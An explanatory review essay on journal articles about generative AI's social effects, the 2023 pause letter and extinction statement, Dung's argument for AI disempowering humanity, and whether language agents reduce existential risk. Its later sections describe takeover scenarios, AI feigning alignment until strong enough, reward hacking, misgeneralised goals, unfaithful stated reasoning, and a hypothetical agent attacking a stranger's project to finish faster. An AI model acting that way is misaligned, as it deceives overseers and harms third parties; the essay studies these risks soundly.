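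Peterson's own test of real models partly supports the assumption that AI omits the tails, but it also suggests a remedy. Peterson asked four models from 2023 and 2024 what human well-being depends on according to philosophers. Together, their answers mentioned Aristotle 4,779 times and Avicenna, a major philosopher of the Islamic world, 83 times. When the prompt named a region, such as China or the Islamic world, an index of how evenly the answers were spread rose from 0.55 to 0.86, where 1 is perfectly even. Part of that increase is automatic, because asking about 34 regions will produce more names than asking one general question. Still, the models could supply rarer names when asked, and people in the simulation have no way to ask. The danger is therefore greatest for users who don't know there is more to ask for.

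Later research has mostly refined the theory. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which a population does better if people can overrule the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer fails. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives an example of AI influence that detectors would miss, in which a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes the article without its help, but still uses its list. There is also some direct evidence of narrowing. Acemoglu et al cite a writing experiment in which texts by different ChatGPT users were much more alike.

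Nobody has yet measured how much people reduce their own effort when AI becomes cheaper or better. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) makes this criticism of another knowledge-collapse model, one about AI agents, and it applies equally to Peterson's. Until someone measures this effect, the factor of 2.3 describes only the simulation.

### Who loses work?

Summaries that save readers time may also put people out of work. In *Generative AI and human labor*, a column accepted in August 2023, AbuMusab (2023) asks why job loss to automation became a scandal only when it reached artists, writers and academics. When robots replaced car workers, educated people called the change inevitable and told the workers to retrain. In 1979, Fiat advertised a car as "hand built by robots".

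AbuMusab, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, examines the complaint that image generators steal from artists. If the theft lies in using finished works, human artists who sample one another are thieves too. If it lies in the mechanical way the AI produces pictures, robot arms are theft too, since engineers modelled them on the movements of skilled workers, and so would be an artificial fitness trainer built from the voices, bodies and knowledge of real trainers. AbuMusab concludes that either all these replacements are theft or none are, and that people who object only to image generators are defending their own class.

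The charge of snobbery is fair, but the argument about theft is too quick. Copyright protects a painting but not a way of moving one's arm, so the cases differ legally, regardless of the work's prestige. Human sampling isn't always innocent either, since musicians often need a licence for it. An artist can consistently object to unlicensed copying and think that the car workers deserved better. AbuMusab's stronger point, about sympathy and influence, holds even if the theft argument fails.

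AbuMusab writes that, increasingly, "everyone" is replaceable. At best, this future could bring universal payments and a life of leisure, and at worst it could leave displaced workers to fend for themselves. AbuMusab hopes for something in between. Aida Ponce Del Castillo asked a narrower question in the title of another contribution, *Generative AI, generating precariousness for workers?* Precariousness is a separate concern from replacement, because people can keep working and still end up with less secure or worse-paid jobs. Data & Society (2024), an American research institute, warns that generative AI in the workplace can devalue human labour and extend older methods of controlling workers by algorithm.

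### Whose work builds the systems?

Generative AI also depends on labour that its users rarely see. Some of it is unpaid and unintentional, and Morreale and colleagues call the people who do it "unwitting labourers" in the title of their paper. Anyone who has clicked on pictures of traffic lights to prove they are human has probably labelled images for machine learning, and people who posted essays or drawings online years ago supplied training material without knowing it.

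Other people do the work for wages, as the labelers who ranked answers for InstructGPT did. According to Data & Society, the industry often relies on legal grey areas, for example by sending data work to countries where companies can get around labour laws. *The poverty of ethical AI*, by Muldoon, Cant, Graham and Ustek-Spilda, draws on fieldwork on impact sourcing, in which an outsourcing company deliberately hires disadvantaged people and presents the jobs as a way out of poverty. That claim needs to be checked where the work is done, because a customer on another continent sees the finished labels but not the wages or the hours.

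Unwitting contributors and data workers need different remedies. Unwitting contributors could ask for the right to consent or a share of the proceeds, but better hourly pay wouldn't help people who never knew they were working. Data workers have an employer and could bargain with it, although Data & Society finds them isolated, in precarious jobs and struggling to organise. Screenwriters were in a much stronger position. The Writers Guild of America won limits on the studios' use of AI after a long strike in 2023, and Ponce Del Castillo devoted a second column to the lessons of that agreement. Similarly, in AbuMusab's optimistic future, artists and writers are "louder" than the blue-collar workers before them, and their pressure may change policies.

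## How did the journal's authors answer the pause letter and the extinction warnings?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the pause letter, online on 22 March. The institute asked every AI laboratory to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules with independent experts, and outsiders would audit them. The institute cited the risks of propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might replace humanity. It also asked for new regulators and legal liability for harm. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that the institute did not want to ban all AI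 research or the use of products already on sale. The letter's web page lists 31,810 signatures.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta had signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

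The extinction statement proposes no measures, so a company director could sign it without changing any plans. Following the pause letter would have delayed the same companies' work by at least six months. Gill's complaint about an industry that builds what it believes may threaten humanity therefore applies much better to the executives who signed the statement than to the campaigners behind the letter.

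### Were the demands well argued?

Chomanski (2023), in *Pauses, parrots, and poor arguments*, replied within three months. Chomanski objects to the pause letter and also to a response from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which wanted a pause too but thought it wrong to concentrate on predicted existential risks and leave out present-day harms. The "parrots" are presumably the "stochastic parrots" of a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the pause letter lists that paper first among its evidence, so the two sides partly relied on the same research. Chomanski's argument runs roughly as follows:

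1. Both institutes recommend restrictions on the development of generative AI.
2. Political philosophy and economics show that real-world constraints can defeat a policy that sounds sensible.
3. Neither institute shows that its recommendations would survive those constraints.
4. The recommendations are therefore "severely underargued".

This conclusion is about the quality of the arguments, so a pause might still have been a good idea. Economists often mention that officials have limited information and interests of their own, so a government might not do better even if AI companies are reckless.

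The charge fits the pause letter fairly well. The institute wrote only one sentence in it about government enforcement. In a note, the institute listed technologies that society had already paused: human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics, and research that makes germs more dangerous in order to study them. None of these promised companies nearly as much profit as AI. But an open letter has to be short, and the institute published separate policy recommendations three weeks later.

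The laboratories did not pause, and they have since trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. 134,015 people have signed that statement.

### Four answers in one editorial

*Artificial thinking and doomsday projections* (White, Brandt and colleagues, 2023), an editorial that the journal accepted on 27 October 2023, discusses the warnings. The four scholars write in turn and don't try to reach a common position.

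Jeffrey White, a philosopher who edited the Student Forum, is the most worried. White cites Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who expects competition among AI systems to favour those that preserve themselves. White also imagines a future that could go wrong even without hostile AI. AI manages almost everything for generations, with "humanity on autopilot", and nobody checks what it does. If the system hallucinated, people who had handed its oversight to another AI might never find out. White doubts that a pause or regulation would guarantee a better result.

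Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes a takeover in which AI systems actively seize power from the danger that AI spreads into so many areas that the world becomes too complex for people to understand or direct. A six-month halt on larger models would do little about the second danger, because offices, banks and ministries could keep handing decisions to the models they already had.

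Dietrich Brandt, a physicist who spent decades designing systems that people and machines operate together, gives finance as an example. Trading software already reacts faster than any person, and he fears that AI will respond to tiny fluctuations that would once have been lost in market noise. A banker with microseconds to decide cannot consult an ethical code. Brandt also has little faith in company mission statements, which people recite like a "magic mantra" while executives maximise profits.

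Brandt therefore proposes an international AI safety foundation modelled on aviation, with training and continuous supervision for everyone involved. The editorial names two models: the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent non-profit that advises, and the aviation safety office of the US Federal Aviation Administration, an agency that can ground aircraft. Since Brandt wants protection against "short-term profit and greed", advice alone would probably not be enough. Brandt also notes that such institutions came after serious disasters. Learning from disasters would not work for the worst accidents covered by the extinction statement, because no one would be left to apply the lessons.

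Larry Stapleton, an information systems scholar and self-described "AI centrist", is broadly optimistic. Stapleton once saw a bank automate part of its bereavement service, which gave staff more time to care for grieving families. Stapleton expects European regulation to help and thinks the software industry wants it purely out of self-interest, because customers distrust unregulated products and companies fear lawsuits. That is a plausible reason to expect some rules but a weaker reason to expect good ones, since a rule that reassures customers may do nothing about risks they can't see.

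Soeffner, who describes language models as "not-not-thinking", questions alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims and values that people intend. Soeffner infers from the history of media that people adapt to new machines more than machines adapt to people. In this account, developers will then adapt the machines to the changed people, and the cycle will continue without any real aim. Soeffner also reports a test by the artist Mo Salemy, who asked GPT the same questions about gender in English and Farsi. The English answers treated transgender people with respect, while the Farsi answers repeated the Iranian government's condemnation of them. Soeffner would like developers to correct the Farsi answers, but points out that this would spread the trainers' values, which nobody chose for that purpose.

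Soeffner's point can hold even if alignment succeeds. A navigation app can do exactly what drivers want and still leave them unable to find their way without it. People's wishes make a poor fixed target for alignment if the machines keep changing them. How far this has happened would have to be measured, and Soeffner offers no evidence on it apart from a remark about social media and politics.

### Hype, and what counts as safe

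Companies that want regulation for their own benefit may also influence what it covers. In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P, a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, objects to the "hype" about AI safety and argues that governments and corporations dominate it. In an article for the website Policy Circle, Deepak P explains that safety standards may address only obvious harm, so an exploitative or unfair system could still carry a "Safe AI" label. For example, a recruitment program that never insults applicants or leaks data might still quietly mark down everyone from a poor district. Large companies would gain a marketing advantage from the label, while smaller ones might struggle to afford the tests.

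The criticism fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter. Company heads signed the statement, and a standard aimed only at extinction would ignore the recruitment program. But the pause letter's writers wanted to stop the largest companies, and said that society must not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". A safety standard can also include fairness, so the objection applies only to a narrow definition of safety.

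In *Game changer*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the wider American debate through testimony to the US Congress and AI manifestos from 2023. They identified the topics by reading, then used semantic network analysis to map how words and ideas in the texts connect. They found what they call a polylogue, a debate with many sides, with a sharp divide between several "pro-tech" groups, which emphasised innovation and economic benefits, and several "pro-rights" groups, which put human rights and safety first.

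In this picture safety and rights are on the same side, while Deepak P and the Distributed AI Research Institute worry that one will crowd out the other. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a civil-rights group and a group worried about extinction may both oppose an industry that wants fewer rules and still compete for a legislator's attention. The study shows how people argued in 2023, which is useful for recognising hype, but a word map cannot show whether any of the predictions were exaggerated.

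### Dung's argument for catastrophe

The journal printed several arguments about the danger itself. The early 2025 issues that dblp lists include Morgan Luck's paper on why domination by a friendly super-AI "might not be so bad" and Rebecca Raper's short comment that people need risk-averse AI more than AI with human values. The most detailed argument for expecting catastrophe is Dung's (2024) *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Dung thinks much of the case for existential risk is in blog posts and reports that don't state every step, which leaves critics without a clear argument to answer.

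Humanity is permanently disempowered, in Dung's sense, if it can never again determine its own future. Extinction is one way for this to happen. Another is for people to end up like chimpanzees, whose living conditions depend on what a more powerful species wants. An AI is "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed if it tried. The argument has five premises:

1. **By 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity.** Language models have improved with more data, more computing power and more adjustable values. Dung cites an estimate that the computing power available for training will grow about ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100. The AI would not have to be better than people at everything. An advantage in hacking, persuasion or military strategy might be enough, especially if millions of copies worked together without getting tired.
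2. **If people can build such AI, they will.** It promises enormous profits and military advantages. Ideas spread and computers get cheaper, so in time many countries, companies and even small groups could build it, and all of them would have to refrain.
3. **If they build it, at least one such AI will be misaligned**, meaning that it will not try to do what its designers want. Designers cannot list everything people care about, and a system that behaves well in training may behave differently elsewhere. A clever system might also pretend to be aligned until it was strong enough to stop pretending.
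4. **If such a misaligned AI exists, at least one will try to disempower humanity.** Dung relies here on instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for almost any end. An AI that only wants to make paperclips will make more of them if it controls more resources and nobody can switch it off.
5. **If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.** This is nearly true by definition, because Dung has already defined "capable" as succeeding if one tries. Only the date could be wrong.

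Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, most likely by causing human extinction. That would make misaligned AI one of the most likely causes of death for children born today.

The argument is valid, so its strength depends on how probable the premises are. Dung invites readers to supply their own numbers. If a reader accepts the fifth premise as certain and gives each of the first four an 80% chance, assuming that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. Dung treats such a result as a minimum for the conclusion's probability, since there are other routes to the same outcome, such as terrorists releasing a dangerous AI on purpose. A 6% chance of losing control of the future would justify a great deal of caution, but it is far below the certainty implied by "will" in the conclusion.

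Dung and Chomanski both see real-world obstacles to regulating AI. Chomanski uses them to criticise those who call for regulation, while Dung treats such obstacles as part of the reason to expect a catastrophe. Dung considers the objection that countries have restrained the use of nuclear weapons and could do the same with AI, but replies that only states with large, visible projects can build nuclear weapons, that the weapons add almost nothing to economic growth, and that nobody disputes their danger.

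Progress since 2024 has made the premise about capability easier to accept. When Dung was writing, several researchers still thought language models lacked some ingredient of intelligence that making them larger would not supply. In 2026, an AI model helped find a counterexample in algebra, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger versions of that view.

The step from misalignment to seizing power is much less secure. By Dung's definition, a chatbot that flatters people because its training rewarded flattery is misaligned, but it has no obvious reason to seize power. The argument requires a system that relentlessly pursues one set of goals. Dung admits that a mind with many competing drives, like a human one, might not do this, but replies that current training methods tend to produce systems that do. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the logic of instrumental convergence in 2024.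 According to AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Gallow found "grains of truth" in it but thought that calling catastrophe the default outcome vastly overstates the case.

Preston Estep argues that much speculation about an AI takeover comes from imagining AI as too much like a living creature. This objection applies more to Dung's comparisons with chimpanzees and gorillas than to the paperclip example, which requires only a goal and a plan. Dung's argument also requires just one power-seeking system among many, so critics can't refute it by showing that most AI systems would be harmless.

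### Would language agents be safer?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that a different AI design, the language agent, could make alignment much easier. The paper, one of the journal's more reassuring, went online in August 2023. Both philosophers were fellows at the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, when they posted the argument online for an essay contest.

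A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to pursue a goal. It stores its goals, observations and plans in a file as ordinary sentences. The program records what happens, then uses the model to select the memories that matter and then to make a plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an experiment by Park and colleagues, who put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, Sam Moore, had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking the other residents for their votes. By evening the whole town was discussing the campaign.

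The paper considers three obstacles to alignment. One is that designers often reward the wrong thing. Researchers wanted an AI to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to turn the red brick upside down. With a language agent, they could write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the agent would not treat flipping the brick as a solution.

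An AI can also learn the wrong goal even from a suitable reward. In one experiment, an AI learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it collected them for their own sake. A language agent that has the goal in writing should see that spare keys are useless. Finally, people can read a language agent's plan, but they can't read the reasons for a decision in the billions of numbers inside a neural network. A weaker AI could check each plan and block the dangerous ones.

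To estimate the effect on existential risk, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from four probabilities given by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose work also influenced Dung. They assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as an agent that can pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. Each row in the table is also conditional on the rows above it being true.

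| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than AGI without this safeguard | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AGI systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
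| **All four together** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

The large reductions make a catastrophe 200 times less likely, but they probably count the same benefit more than once. The second number applies only if safe AGI has turned out to be much harder to build, which would mean that language agents have not made alignment easy. Yet the paper lowers that number on the grounds that they have. Lowering only the first number, to 0.04, gives a total of about 1%, which matches the paper's more modest summary that the risk should fall by roughly a factor of ten.

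The estimate also leaves out people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe. A critic, Yum, argued that an agent that reliably follows instructions is more useful to such people, so better alignment could make the world less safe overall. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original claim was only about humans losing control.

The language model inside the agent is a more serious difficulty. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future GPT-10 with secret goals of its own, and answer that it would not know its words were steering an agent. That reasonably described early systems such as AutoGPT, but developers now train models specifically to work as agents and tell them which tools they control. InstructGPT, one of the paper's own examples, also points to a problem inside the model. Its developers trained it to give helpful answers to harmless questions, and it went on to explain how to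 steal without getting caught. Putting such a model inside an agent and giving it a written goal doesn't remove what it learned in training.

The written plan may also be a poor guide to why the model acted as it did. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who added hints to their questions, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a language agent's prompts would contain no such hints, and that GPT-4 did not make the mistake when they tried similar questions. But an agent that works in the world also reads messages and web pages its designers did not write, and any of these could contain a hint.

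Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected common sense to keep an agent within the intended meaning of its instructions, and plain sentences such as "Do not harm humans" to restrain it further. But suppose a company tells an agent to test the security of the company's software, and the agent attacks a stranger's project because that is quicker. If asked separately, the model may well answer that such an attack would be harmful. It would then have the common sense that the paper relies on, and would have attacked anyway. Plain English makes it easier to tell an AI what people want, but the AI still has to do it. Without evidence that agents reliably do so, the first number in the table should stay closer to Carlsmith's 0.40 than to 0.04.
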